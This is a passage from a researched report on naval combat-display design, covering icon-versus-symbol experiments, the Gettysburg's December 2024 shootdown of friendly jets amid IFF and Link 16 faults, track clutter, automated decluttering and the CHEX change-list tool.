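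Vision also feels accurate, although many different scenes could produce the same flat image and the brain has to make assumptions to choose among them. It assumes that light comes from above, so a shaded disc can look like a bump, then like a hollow when someone turns the page upside down. Another assumption makes people scale distances wrongly in perspective views. People seldom notice these errors in daily life.

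The feeling of completeness is misleading too. In a 1998 experiment by Simons and Levin, an experimenter asked pedestrians for directions. Two men carrying a door walked between them, and a different person took the experimenter's place behind it. Most of the pedestrians did not notice.

Designers share these intuitions, and cheaper graphics made it easy to act on them. They could also cite Stanley Roscoe's respected 1968 principle of "pictorial realism", under which a display should resemble what it represents. Roscoe was trying to improve obscure cockpit instruments. Smallman and St. John accept that the principle helped there, but they complain that later designers took it much further than he intended.

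### Icons and symbols in search and naming tests

In the first of the 2001 search experiments, Smallman and colleagues gave each of four groups of eight students a different display. Two groups saw a flat map, one with symbols from MIL-STD-2525B and one with realistic icons. The other two saw the same kinds of tracks in a perspective view. Participants studied a poster of their symbols or icons for five minutes and had to score above 90% on a quiz before they started. Their searches for features other than altitude and climb gave these results:

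| What participants searched for | Result |
|---|---|
| Type, such as fighter or cruiser | 5.3 seconds faster with symbols; about 13 times as many errors with icons |
| Friend, hostile, neutral or unknown | Faster with symbols; no reliable difference in errors |
| Heading, on the flat map | 5.3 seconds faster with icons |
| Heading, in the perspective view | 10.9 seconds faster with symbols; error rate above 36% with icons |
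| Speed | 4.9 seconds faster with icons |

All of the delay in finding types came from combining icons with a perspective view, and the error rate for that combination was above 20% on the task. On the flat map, participants found types about as quickly with icons as with symbols but still made more mistakes.

The 36% error rate for heading counts less against icons than it seems to, because part of the difference between icons and symbols comes from the lines showing each track's course. In the perspective view, the researchers drew these lines in perspective for icons but as on a flat map for symbols, so a symbol's line pointing to the upper right always meant northeast. A designer could change the lines and keep the icons.

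In an earlier experiment, participants named single symbols faster than single icons, but largely because many symbols contained the first letter of the answer, such as "F" for fighter. Symbols without letters had a much smaller advantage. In a second naming experiment, reported in *Symbicons* (Smallman, Oonk and colleagues, 2001), 36 students spoke their answers into a microphone. They named symbols about 0.4 seconds faster than icons and about 12% more accurately, and symbols without letters again outperformed the corresponding icons.

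None of these students knew military symbols beforehand, which should have favored the icons. Accuracy with icons improved during the second naming experiment, but the gap in speed did not shrink. The session lasted only about 20 minutes, so the results are weak evidence about operators who have used icons for years.

Winters and colleagues' participants, mostly Navy personnel, were closer to the real users. They searched for friendly aircraft that had not answered an IFF challenge, and the icons did not show this either. The search took 54 seconds with icons in a perspective view and about 41 seconds with flat symbols and the text readout in the same fixed corner of the screen. The icon display also showed more tracks and had a vertical line under each aircraft, and this clutter may explain some of the delay.

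In the fighter-counting task, three of the nine people using icons miscounted, all because they included an RF-5, a reconnaissance aircraft with the same airframe and therefore the same icon as one of the fighters. Three errors are too few to establish a rate, but they show that icons cannot distinguish aircraft with the same shape, however good the graphics. A letter inside a symbol can give an aircraft's mission.

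### What goes wrong with a lifelike picture

Real aircraft look alike, and so do many ships. The RF-5 is an extreme case, but cruiser and frigate icons were also hard to tell apart. Designers can make an abstract symbol as different from the others as necessary, but realistic icons of similar craft have to look similar.

An icon's outline also has to show both heading, by turning the model, and climb or descent, by tilting it. In a perspective view, a turn and a tilt can look the same. The experimenters drew their icons as seen from the south, 45 degrees above the horizontal. From there, a foot of movement north and a foot of movement upward shift a point equally far up the screen. An aircraft flying due east and climbing at 15 degrees points in the same direction on the screen as a level aircraft heading 15 degrees north of east. An aircraft heading northeast and descending at 15 degrees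 points about 24 degrees above the horizontal on the screen, which on a flat map would be roughly halfway between east and northeast.

A climb as gentle as Flight 655's would cause only slight confusion, but exaggerating the icon's tilt to make such a climb visible also makes the heading harder to read.

An icon's appearance depends on where the viewer is. A small icon may represent a small aircraft or a distant one, and an aircraft seen head-on shows little of its shape. Smallman and St. John argue that the viewer has to separate what the object is from where it is, and that time pressure makes this harder.

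Realistic icons pose a further problem for air defense because the computer can't draw one until the track has a type. If the Vincennes's display had used icons and followed the operator's "F-14" tag, Rogers would have seen a small fighter approaching. A picture of a fighter would probably look more like something the radar had observed than a typed tag would, though these experiments did not test that.

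### Symbicons

Smallman and colleagues tried to keep the advantages of both realistic icons and standard symbols in a hybrid called the symbicon. They put the letter or logo from a standard symbol inside a simplified outline of an aircraft or ship, and filled the outline with the usual color for friend, hostile, neutral or unknown. The outline turns to show heading while the letter stays upright.

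The second naming experiment compared symbicons with symbols and realistic icons, with 12 students in each group. Participants named the type as quickly and accurately with symbicons as with symbols. The researchers also expected symbicons to beat symbols for heading and for telling aircraft from ships. They found no reliable difference for heading, and symbicons were faster for telling aircraft from ships only in the first block of trials. They called the overall performance "disappointing" and suggested that naming one item at a time was too easy to reveal a difference.

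Smallman and colleagues later ran a search experiment and reported in their 2002 review that symbicons were "as good, if not better" than the alternatives for type, affiliation, heading and category. By 2005 Smallman and St. John were describing such caricatured icons as extremely successful in both performance and preference. The search result supports the more modest conclusion that symbicons reduced performance little and sometimes improved it.

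The design has two weaknesses for a warship. First, symbicons drop the standard frame, so only color shows identity. This removes the backup that shape provides when color fails, although the researchers reasoned that it loses no information. Second, they used a single fighter outline for every aircraft, including helicopters and missiles, so an unidentified airliner would have looked like a fighter. The researchers planned to revisit the outlines, and a neutral shape for unknown aircraft would avoid this problem.

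### How well the theory explains the preference

The evidence that users perform poorly with realistic icons is much more detailed than the evidence that they prefer them. Smallman and St. John write, without giving figures, that users rated realistic icons as preferable and expected them to help. The write-ups of the search and symbicon experiments include times and errors but no ratings.

Operators may also have had good reasons to like icons. Icons showed an aircraft's type and the Aegis symbols they knew did not, so some of the enthusiasm may have been for the extra information rather than the realism. Smallman and St. John themselves suggest that users may ask for realism because they fear designers will leave out something they need. A fairer test of preference would have operators choose between icons and symbols that both show type.

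People don't always prefer pictures. In *Learning and Preference for Icon-Based Interface* (1987), participants learned icons easily but preferred words or labeled icons to icons alone. The study concerned a computer interface rather than a tactical map, but it suggests that whether people prefer pictures depends on the alternatives.

Another possibility is that operators are bad at predicting what will help them. They expected Winters and colleagues' text readout to work better beside the track than in a fixed corner, but its position made no consistent difference, and the fixed readout was faster in the fighter-counting task. This mistake had nothing to do with realism. Naive realism is the narrower claim that people overrate lifelike displays and underrate plain ones. Its best support comes from a different kind of display. Smallman and St. John found that people overrated an instant replay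 of events and underrated a plain list of changes. They also cite Hegarty, Kriz and Cate (2003), who found that animations did little for understanding compared with still pictures. That finding shows a limit of realism, but it does not show that people fail to foresee it.

The theory allows for realism to help in some cases, and the experiments found several. People found headings faster with icons on a flat map, and in *Promoting Rapid Situation Awareness in Tactical Displays* they also remembered headings better with icons. Speeds were easier to find too, though this may be because the course line was the only black line on an icon, while a symbol also had a black frame. The second search experiment does not support the 2002 review's claim that icons make it easier to tell aircraft from ships. Participants took about 10 seconds with icons in perspective and 8 with flat symbols, and the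 difference was not reliable.

Realism may help most when someone first uses a display. A 1986 study by Florence and Geiselman found a small advantage for icons on flat maps, but its participants had only one minute to learn them. Smallman and colleagues criticized the short training as unfair to symbols, but the result may also show that icons are useful to people with little training. According to *Measuring Icon Complexity*, earlier research found that resemblance to the real object helps people understand an icon at first, while distinctiveness helps them identify it. Resemblance therefore benefits someone who sees a display once, while a crew that uses it every day needs distinctive icons.

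The harm may also come from detail rather than realism itself. *The Effects of the Visual Metaphor in Determining Icon Efficacy* (McDougall, Curry and De Bruijn, 2001) notes that realistic icons tend to be visually complex and that complexity impairs performance. McFadden and colleagues found that even the simple icons in MIL-STD-2525B were harder to find and recognize when they were complex or resembled one another. These findings favor the caricature, which keeps a familiar outline and drops most of the detail.

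### Choosing a display by vote or demonstration

A demonstration is a poor way to discover these problems. The presenter usually knows what every track is and tells the audience, so they do not have to identify anything. An officer who mistakes a frigate for a cruiser without saying so is not corrected, and leaves with the impression that the picture was easy to read. The audience is also seeing the display for the first time, when an icon's resemblance to the real object helps most.

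A vote taken after such a demonstration mainly measures how easy the display feels. The vote would be more informative if operators first did timed tasks with each display on a crowded picture, including aircraft that look alike but have different missions, and then saw their own times and errors. Several sessions would be better than one, because accuracy with icons improved even within 20 minutes. Every display should also show the same information, because otherwise operators may prefer one only for a label that the others lack.

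Operators' opinions are still useful for other questions, because operators know which facts they need during an engagement and their objections can reveal what a designer has left out. After a timed task, asking them what they could not find draws on that knowledge more directly than asking which picture they liked.

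## How consoles show missing IFF replies and broken data links

Symbols can only show data the ship has received. When an IFF reply never arrives, or a friendly aircraft drops off the data link, a console may leave a blank, and the operator has to work out why. Such blanks contributed to the Gettysburg's attack on two American jets in December 2024, although the Navy's investigators put more weight on training and command.

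### What silence can mean

An empty IFF field has at least five possible explanations:

- The aircraft or missile is hostile and cannot answer an encrypted challenge.
- The aircraft is friendly but its transponder is off or broken, as investigators suspected of the Tornado that a Patriot unit shot down in 2003.
- The ship's interrogator, which sends the challenges and receives the replies, is broken.
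- The aircraft answered, but the ship's computers did not attach the reply to its track.
- The ship has not challenged the aircraft recently, or challenged the wrong area, as in the 1988 gate error.

A missing IFF reply can mean that a track is hostile or that equipment has failed, and only the first is a reason to fire. How much a missing reply should worry a crew depends on how often friendly aircraft also fail to show one. Suppose, for illustration, that a track has a one-in-ten chance of being a missile and is otherwise a friendly aircraft, and that missiles never reply. If only 2% of friendly aircraft show no reply, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to about 85%. If faults leave half of friendly aircraft without a visible reply, the chance rises to only about 18%. An operator therefore can't interpret a missing reply without knowing the condition of the equipment.

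If the fault is aboard the ship, repeating the challenge helps little, because the same fault will probably block the next reply. Checking whether other known friendly aircraft are still replying is more useful. If several are not, the ship's own equipment is the likely cause.

### Tracks that vanish, freeze or return as new

A track can also lose its source of data. If the radar stops detecting an aircraft, the computer can keep moving the symbol along its last known course and speed. The symbol looks live, although its position is a prediction. A jet flying at 300 knots covers five nautical miles in a minute, so if it turned 90 degrees just after the last detection, its symbol would be about seven miles from the real aircraft a minute later. A system that does not predict positions leaves the symbol at the last detected position.

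Eventually the system drops the track. An empty patch of screen could then mean the aircraft has landed, left the area or passed out of the radar's view. If the radar detects the aircraft again, the computer may open a new track with a new number and no identity. The crew then has to identify it again, perhaps without realizing that somebody already has.

### The Gettysburg's equipment

The Gettysburg was responsible for the air defense of the USS Harry S. Truman's strike group. The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025, and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes it as the most heavily redacted of four reports on the carrier's deployment. The passages quoted in the press describe faults in the data in some detail, but not the consoles' layout or exact symbols.

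Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, relied on unnamed informants and appeared before the investigation was published. The investigation confirmed much of the account's outline, including the faults in IFF and Link 16, but the details of what individual operators saw remain less certain.

The table combines the two accounts. Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) is a network that merges radar measurements from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks.

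| System | What it normally provides | Condition that night |
|---|---|---|
| SPY-1 radar | The ship's own air tracks | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing |
| E-2D Hawkeye | A view from a radar aircraft overhead | Radar problems |
| IFF | Encrypted replies from friendly aircraft | Not working properly |
| Link 16 | Shared tracks, and friendly aircraft's own reports of position and identity | Down for about three hours that evening; faults in the aircraft's reports |
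| CEC | Shared tracks from several radars | Down, according to Eyer; the investigators also called it deficient |

The IFF system had failed in several ways during the deployment. The investigators' list, quoted by TWZ, includes out-of-date replies on the display, encrypted Mode 5 replies that did not appear, IFF data that did not correlate with CEC, and "spiral tracks". An out-of-date reply could stay on the screen after the aircraft had moved, and a missing Mode 5 reply would make a friendly aircraft seem not to have replied, so an operator could not rely on either a displayed reply or the absence of one. A reply that did not correlate with CEC would not attach to the shared track. The spiral tracks were presumably false.

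Aircraft send precise participant location and identification (PPLI) messages over Link 16, which should have provided a second way to recognize the jets. But Eyer writes that PPLI messages, Mode 5 replies and electronic-warfare reports all tended to get stuck in the same part of Aegis, the command and decision software. If so, three apparently independent sources could fail together, and the absence of all three would be much weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed.

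These faults predated that night. The Indian think tank CAPSS (2026) writes that the ship had known problems with IFF, CEC and Link 16 when it deployed. According to Business Insider, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the ship's core interoperability system early in the deployment, which affected identification, track reporting and other functions.

### From returning jets to "unknown" tracks

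The Truman launched its strike on Yemen at about 5 p.m. Greenwich time on 21 December, according to Air Force Times. Link 16 was down from about 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the strike group expected, and the carrier's commanders reassigned more of the returning aircraft to air defense.

When those aircraft began heading back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the Gettysburg's CIC. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the incoming operators did not know about the IFF malfunction. Several watchstanders told investigators that IFF failed often, but they could know this without realizing that it was down at that moment. The investigators attributed the error partly to a "false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

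The helicopter landed at about the same time. A cruiser shuts down a large part of its radar during a landing to avoid harming the helicopter. Eyer writes that the radar detected the jet again afterwards and someone identified it as a "Vampire", the Navy's term for an incoming anti-ship missile.

Meanwhile, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The published accounts do not explain why. Tracks missing from the screen may have encouraged the belief, because the screen looks the same whether a jet has landed or the radar has lost it. A crew that believed this would have found any new track approaching the carrier suspicious.

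The jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) attributes this to the shift change, the helicopter landing and the faults in IFF and the E-2D's radar. It isn't clear whether a person or the computer assigned the label. Either way, "unknown" accurately described what the crew could establish. The missing replies alone could not justify the crew's further decision that the tracks were missiles.

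A safeguard in the weapon system did not catch the mistake. By Eyer's account, Aegis automatically sends an IFF challenge before a missile launch and will not fire at a target that gives a valid Mode 5 reply. If a friendly aircraft's reply gets stuck in the software, the safeguard permits the launch as it would against a real missile.

### Who saw friendly aircraft

At 11:25 p.m., as the Gettysburg began firing, the strike group's lawyer saw "blue tracks" (friendly ones) where the display had shown an anti-ship missile. Air Force Times does not report which display this was, or whether the color changed because new data arrived or because someone corrected the identity. The cruiser launched both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26, so the change left almost no time to stop them.

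Others may have had the answer earlier. Station HYPO's account includes three:

- At least one operator on the Gettysburg received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet before the helicopter landing.
- Another identified the jet from its radar emissions and reported this by pressing a button. The report got stuck in the computer, a problem that the Navy's engineers had known about since 2021.
- Someone on the carrier announced over the air-defense radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for people to notice.

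If the first report is right, the reduction in radar coverage may have separated a good identification from the aircraft it described. In the second, the missing data was a message that the operator had sent and had reason to think others could see. The captain had no sign that it existed. A receipt on the sender's console would have shown that the message had not arrived, and the operator could have spoken up.

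The confusion continued after the first launch. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The battle watch captain, who monitored the engagement for the strike group's admiral, gave no order to stop for almost five minutes. The cruiser also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. AP writes that the ship stopped its second missile shortly before impact, which would mean someone aboard had recognized the mistake within about a minute. The jet's crew described only a missile whose motor burned out before it passed behind them.

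### Displays, training and command

The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), does not mention displays. It blames a lack of joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" (crew members speaking up to correct an error) on the cruiser, and poor cohesion across the strike group.

The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. According to The Aviationist, the cruiser took no part in planning the strike, and members of its CIC team did not understand when or how the aircraft would return. A crew with a clear return plan could have expected friendly jets near the carrier even if every IFF reply was missing.

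Fatigue is harder to assess. Business Insider reports only that it may have played a role. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators on unspecified "physiological and psychological factors". It also quotes their finding that watchstanders across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The investigators also found that the admiral in charge should have stopped the cruiser from firing at the second jet.

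The finding about information is the strongest argument against blaming the equipment, but it describes the whole strike group. Information on the carrier or at one operator's console does not help a captain who never receives it. The investigators held the captain responsible for a decision that was wrong given all the information available, but also found that his team could not help him regain his understanding of the situation.

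Breaking Defense and AP both report that investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. That criticism is fair for people who had seen IFF fail repeatedly, but less fair for the new watch if nobody told them about the current fault and their consoles did not show it. A better display could have offset the poor handover more directly than any of the other causes, because a fault notice on the wall would have stayed up after the watch changed.

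### Showing what is missing

The simplest remedy is to replace the blank IFF field with a short code. Four would cover most cases:

| Code | When it would appear | What the operator still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| NOT ASKED | No recent challenge has covered the track's position | Whether the aircraft would answer |
| NO ANSWER | The ship has challenged the track, and known friends are answering | Whether it is hostile or has a broken transponder |
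| LAST ANSWER 2310 | The track answered at 2310 but not since | Whether the system is still following the same aircraft |
| EQUIPMENT DOWN | The interrogator or the software behind it has failed | Whether the aircraft has answered |

The last code is the hardest to produce. An interrogator can pass its own test while software further along loses the replies, and the Gettysburg's faults were intermittent. A better check would count how many known friends have a current reply on the display, which would test the whole path from aircraft to screen. "Mode 5: 1 of 6 friends answering" would warn a new watch even if all the components passed their own tests. The check needs some friendly aircraft that the ship has identified by other means, and it would be less reliable when Link 16 was also failing.

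In Winters and colleagues' experiment, no symbol showed IFF status, and participants were slow to find silent friendly aircraft. This gives some indirect support for marking IFF status on symbols, but the researchers did not test symbols that showed it or simulate broken equipment.

The Navy's symbol guide provides a boxed "N" for tracks whose data are not live, but the letter does not show whether the last update came five seconds or five minutes ago. Consoles should show the age of the data as a number, with separate numbers for position and identity, because a radar position can be one second old while the last IFF reply is ten minutes old. Fading old tracks is easier to notice than a number, but it would make a threat fainter just when the ship had lost contact with it, a problem that a broken outline at full brightness avoids.

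When the system drops a friendly track, it could leave a marker at the last position, such as "friend, lost 2318". If a new track then appeared nearby, the console could flag the two as possibly the same aircraft. It should not transfer the identity automatically, because it could then give a missile the jet's friendly label. The flag also quickly becomes less useful, since after four minutes a jet flying at 300 knots could be anywhere within 20 miles of the marker.

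A sensor-health panel on the large screen would show the state of IFF, Link 16, CEC and each radar, with the time of the last change. The map could also shade the area that the SPY-1 had stopped covering during a helicopter landing, so that officers would not mistake it for empty sky. But on a ship with constant faults, much of the panel would be amber for weeks, and the crew might stop looking at it. The panel and shading would also add clutter to a crowded screen. The display could reserve its strongest warning for faults that affect a track someone is about to engage, for example by showing "IFF down: no reply expected" beside the order to fire.

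A fair test would put crews through a shift change with an undisclosed IFF fault and measure how soon they noticed it and how many friendly aircraft they engaged. Some of the silent tracks would have to be real missiles. A missile flying at 550 knots covers about nine miles a minute, so a display that made crews doubt whether any silent track was hostile could leave them too little time to save the ship.

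The Navy announced software and training changes with the investigation. Officials told reporters that the service had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. They had found the IFF problem on cruisers and other types of ship, and the Navy was still correcting it in December 2025. TWZ reports that the Navy also began 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to apply lessons from accidents to training. In 2026 Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who heads the Navy's combat-system programs, said that the service could now send software improvements to deployed ships faster than ever, according to Military Embedded Systems. Faster corrections should reduce the number of replies lost inside the ship, but a friendly jet with a broken transponder cannot reply, and the console will still need a way to show what a missing reply could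 mean.

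## Clutter, track density and missed changes

A display can also hide an important track by showing too many others. Clutter consists of displayed items that slow or disrupt the search for the one that matters. It builds up fastest in a saturation raid, when an attacker sends more drones and missiles at once than the defenders can easily handle.

Symbols cover far more of the map than the objects they represent would at true scale. On a square map 1,024 pixels and 256 nautical miles wide, a 24-pixel symbol spans six miles, and the symbols of two missiles flying two miles apart overlap by about two-thirds. Twenty tracks scattered at random over this map would produce 0.4 overlapping pairs on average, while 200 tracks would produce about 44. The number of overlaps grows roughly with the square of the number of tracks, because every track can overlap every other. A real raid would produce more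 overlaps, since missiles from the same launch site tend to arrive along similar paths.

Labels overlap before symbols do, because a 12-character tag at eight pixels per character covers 24 miles of this map. Close spacing also makes it harder for computers to match one ship's tracks with another's, so a single drone may appear twice. Defenders add more tracks when they fire interceptors, and each hit can leave falling debris on the screen, as the airliner's wreckage did on the Vincennes. Users also add clutter by choice. Lohrenz, Beck and colleagues (2008), in *Measurement and Analysis of Clutter in Electronic Displays*, note that people are tempted to display each new source of data, such as satellite imagery or weather.

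### Search time at 20 and 200 tracks

The usual model of visual search is a straight line:

time = a + b × number of items

Here *a* is the time for steps that happen once, such as understanding the question and giving the answer. The slope, *b*, is the extra time for each item on the screen. In *Visual search for arbitrary objects in real scenes* (Wolfe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2011), people looking for a named object, such as a chair or a bowl, in an indoor scene needed only about 5 milliseconds more for each labeled region.

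Searches of military displays also slow as the number of items increases. Curran (1977), in *Navy Tactical Data Information Display Complexity Effects on Visual Search Reaction Time*, tested 24 sailors who had never used an NTDS console. They looked for a label on a proposed text readout and typed the data beside it, while keeping a letter in memory. They took longer and made more mistakes when the screen showed more labels. Remembering the letter had no reliable effect on search time. Curran also cites earlier research showing that search time depends on how many objects resemble the target, as well as on the total number of objects. Fifty drones should therefore slow the search for a missile more than 50 tankers would.

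The later experiments by McFadden and colleagues and Smallman and colleagues cannot show how search time changes with the number of map symbols, because they kept that number constant. The tanker search by Winters and colleagues allows a rough estimate. Participants using NTDS symbols spent 86 seconds pointing at 44 ships, or about two seconds per ship. Participants whose symbols had letters inside took 35 seconds. If they spent two seconds pointing at each of the six tankers to get its track number, they spent about half a second per ship reading the letters.

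The table applies these estimates to 20 and 200 tracks, assuming that *a* is five seconds:

| How the operator checks each track | Time per track | 20 tracks | 200 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points at it and reads the text | 2 seconds | 45 seconds | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| Reads letters inside the symbol | 0.5 seconds | 15 seconds | 1 minute 45 seconds |
| Finds it as easily as a chair in a room | 0.005 seconds | 5.1 seconds | 6 seconds |

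These are the times for checking every track. An operator looking for a single target would find it about halfway through on average, but would have to check all the tracks to rule out a second. A missile flying at 550 knots covers about 62 nautical miles in 6 minutes 45 seconds, so the first tracks checked would be badly out of date by the end.

The straight line probably underestimates the problem on a crowded screen, because it adds the same checking time for the 200th track as for the 20th. Participants in the same study took about 40 seconds to check the IFF replies of 12 friendly aircraft, many of them in overlapping pairs. That is more than three seconds per aircraft, compared with two for the ships, which rarely overlapped. The tasks differed, but overlap would explain the extra time well.

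### Flat and perspective displays with 296 tracks

Winters and colleagues wanted to know whether earlier comparisons of flat and perspective displays still held with a heavy track load. They divided their 45 participants into five groups of nine. The table shows the three groups that had the text readout in a fixed corner of the screen, with the average time and the number of people who answered correctly:

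| Task | NTDS symbols, flat map | 2525B symbols, flat map | Realistic icons, perspective view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find commercial aircraft over water below 25,000 feet | 113 seconds, 8 of 9 | 92 seconds, 8 of 9 | 80 seconds, 7 of 9 |
| Find tankers | 87 seconds, 8 of 9 | 33 seconds, 9 of 9 | 93 seconds, 9 of 9 |
| Find friendly aircraft with no IFF reply | 41 seconds, 9 of 9 | 42 seconds, 9 of 9 | 54 seconds, 9 of 9 |
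| Count suspect fighters | 27 seconds, 9 of 9 | 13 seconds, 8 of 9 | 25 seconds, 6 of 9 |

The perspective view was fastest for finding low aircraft, but the difference was not statistically reliable. With only nine people per group, the test could easily have missed a real advantage. The researchers suspected that crowding had canceled most of the benefit, because participants could not always tell which vertical line belonged to which aircraft. Participants needed the line to judge an aircraft's altitude and to see whether it was over water, so if they confused two lines, they could end up checking aircraft over land. On a flat map, the symbol showed the aircraft's position. The researchers proposed highlighting the selected aircraft's line, but this would help only after an operator had chosen which aircraft to check.

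During each task, the software filtered irrelevant tracks by reducing them to dots on the flat maps and small cubes in the perspective view, but the researchers thought that these still got in the way. When the readout appeared beside the selected track, its solid background could hide other tracks. The readout had only seven lines of text, about half as many as the Aegis readouts of the time.

Nothing moved during these searches, so the results apply to finding a track in a dense picture but offer little evidence about noticing a new missile among tracks that are all moving.

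### Dimming the less threatening tracks

A computer can choose which tracks to de-emphasize, so operators don't have to select filters. St John, Smallman and colleagues (2005), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested this with 27 experienced Navy users, who monitored a crowded airspace and responded to threatening aircraft. An algorithm used fairly simple rules to continuously rate the threat from each aircraft, and dimmed the symbols of lower-rated ones.

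In this test, dimming made responses to threatening aircraft 25% timelier than on the same display without it. It helped most with threats away from the center of the screen, and 25 of the 27 users preferred it. Users spot-checked the ratings rather than simply accepting them, and dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats.

The obvious danger is that the algorithm dims the one track that matters. An attacker who knew the rules could fly slowly along an airway until the last few minutes. The usual reply is that dimming is not removal, since the symbol stays on the map and the operator can still hook it. A simple calculation shows how much this reply depends on the operator. Suppose there are 50 aircraft, the algorithm leaves ten bright, and the operator checks the bright ones first at two seconds each:

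- Without dimming, the operator finds a single threat after about 50 seconds on average.
- With dimming, a threat among the bright aircraft takes about 10 seconds.
- A threat that the algorithm has wrongly dimmed takes about 60 seconds.

Wrongly dimming an aircraft therefore delays the operator by only about 10 seconds if the operator goes on to check the dimmed aircraft. An operator who stops after the bright ones is as likely to miss it as if the algorithm had removed it from the display.

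The Navy users kept checking, which is good evidence for the reply, but they were trying an unfamiliar aid in an experiment. A crew that had seen the filter work correctly for months would have less reason to check it, and in a raid it would have less time. If the algorithm left 20 of 200 tracks bright, checking those alone would take 40 seconds, and 180 dimmed tracks would remain. The system could reduce the danger by never dimming an unidentified track inside a certain range, and by restoring a track to full brightness whenever it turned toward the ship.

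Dimming would probably not have helped Flight 655. A rule based on origin and direction would have kept the airliner bright, because it came from Iran and was flying toward the cruiser. A rule that factored in its steady climb and civil IFF code might have dimmed it, but the crew would still have needed to see those reasons to weigh them against the F-14 label.

### Why operators miss changes

Operators can also miss a change to a track they have already checked. People normally notice a change because the movement or flicker draws their eyes to it. If the screen goes blank or they look away at that moment, they lose this cue and have to compare the new picture with their memory of the old one. Memory of a scene is usually too sparse for this, so they can miss even large changes, an effect psychologists call change blindness.

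A moving air picture makes the comparison harder still, because the operator has to work out which symbol belongs to which aircraft. In one of the Navy-funded experiments, about 50 aircraft shared a map of 170 by 120 nautical miles. If they were scattered at random, each would be about 10 miles from its nearest neighbor. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers 13 miles in two minutes, so after an interruption of that length, the symbol nearest to an aircraft's old position could easily belong to a different aircraft.

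*Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that people using only the map in that experiment missed as many as 48% of the significant changes during interruptions. They also missed 30% of those that happened while they were watching, because someone whose attention is on one aircraft's data can overlook a change elsewhere on the same screen.

Interruptions are routine in a CIC. An officer may turn away to answer a radio call or, like Rogers, to follow a gun battle. A change of watch has a similar effect, and the Gettysburg's new watch had seen none of the earlier picture when the returning jets appeared.

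### The CHEX change list

Harvey Smallman's answer to missed changes was a tool called CHEX (Change History EXplicit). The computer detects significant changes and adds each one to a table beside the map, with the time, the aircraft's number and a few words such as "new track". Selecting a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and selecting the aircraft highlights its rows. The operator can sort the table by time, aircraft or type of change.

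Smallman and St. John, in *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, describe two experiments. In the first, undergraduates looked for the most threatening changes among either 13 or 40 aircraft, and sometimes had to stop for a minute of mental arithmetic. They used one of four displays:

- the map alone
- the map with a fixed list of changes in order of time
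- the map with the list and a red circle around each changed aircraft
- the map with CHEX

People with only the map correctly identified 34% of the critical changes. They had also been overconfident, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after the task. The fixed list improved performance, but adding the red circles did not improve it further. With 40 aircraft, CHEX users identified changes 80% faster than people with only the map and 40% faster than people with the circles. "80% faster" could mean that they took a fifth of the time or a little over half, but the advantage is large either way. CHEX also worked about as well with 40 aircraft as with 13, which matters more for a raid than the average speed.

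### Instant replay and the limits of a perfect list

The second experiment compared CHEX with instant replay, which showed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed, so a two-minute gap took six seconds to watch. Replay seems a natural way to catch up, which Smallman and St. John attribute to naive realism.

St. John, Smallman and Manes, in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, recruited 35 people, mostly from the general public, and divided them among five displays. Each person monitored three 15-minute scenarios with an average of 36 significant changes, about half of which were aircraft crossing range rings toward the ship. The screen went blank five times in each scenario, for either 30 seconds or two minutes. The results for three of the displays were:

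| Display | Changes reported | Response time for changes while watching | Response time for changes during interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map alone | About 60% | 17 seconds | 23 seconds |
| Map with instant replay | About 60% | 22 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Map with CHEX | 100% | 1 second | 10 seconds |

The response times exclude the interruptions. Replay users missed about as many changes as people with no aid, and they were slower. They still had to spot each change themselves as the replay ran at high speed, and they could not watch the live picture during it. They nevertheless used the replay about 32 times per scenario. Each scenario had only five interruptions, so they must also have replayed events during ordinary monitoring.

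The other two displays marked changed aircraft with red triangles. When the triangles appeared only during a replay, people reported nearly 80% of the changes. When the triangles stayed on the live map, people missed few changes but made more errors than with any other display, because a triangle showed that something had changed but not what. CHEX users made the fewest errors, which suggests that the short description in each row mattered as much as the detection.

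In the experiment, however, CHEX listed exactly the changes that participants had to report, so they could largely copy them from the table. The absence of misses shows that people can use an accurate list quickly, but it does not show how they would cope with a list that left out a turn or reported false dives caused by radar errors. Smallman and St. John acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of reliability and trust.

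The rules for what counts as a change would also affect how the crew saw an aircraft. The experiment did not count changes by aircraft flying along air lanes, so a list built on its rules would have shown nothing for Flight 655, which was inside its airway. A list that covered every aircraft could have shown a new track, a crossing from land to water and a crossing of the 25-mile ring, all of which fit an attack. But it would not have shown a sudden loss of altitude, and an officer who heard "descending" could have checked the list for one. A list that also recorded reassuring changes, such as a steady climb, would have given a fairer picture.

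In a large raid, the list itself would become clutter. The experiment produced about 2.4 changes a minute, but 200 missiles approaching together at 550 knots would add 600 rows in less than six minutes if each crossed rings at 75, 50 and 25 miles. Sorting by threat would help little because nearly every row would describe a missile coming closer. The computer would have to combine rows, for example as "40 tracks inside 50 miles", and give separate rows only to tracks that behaved differently from the rest.

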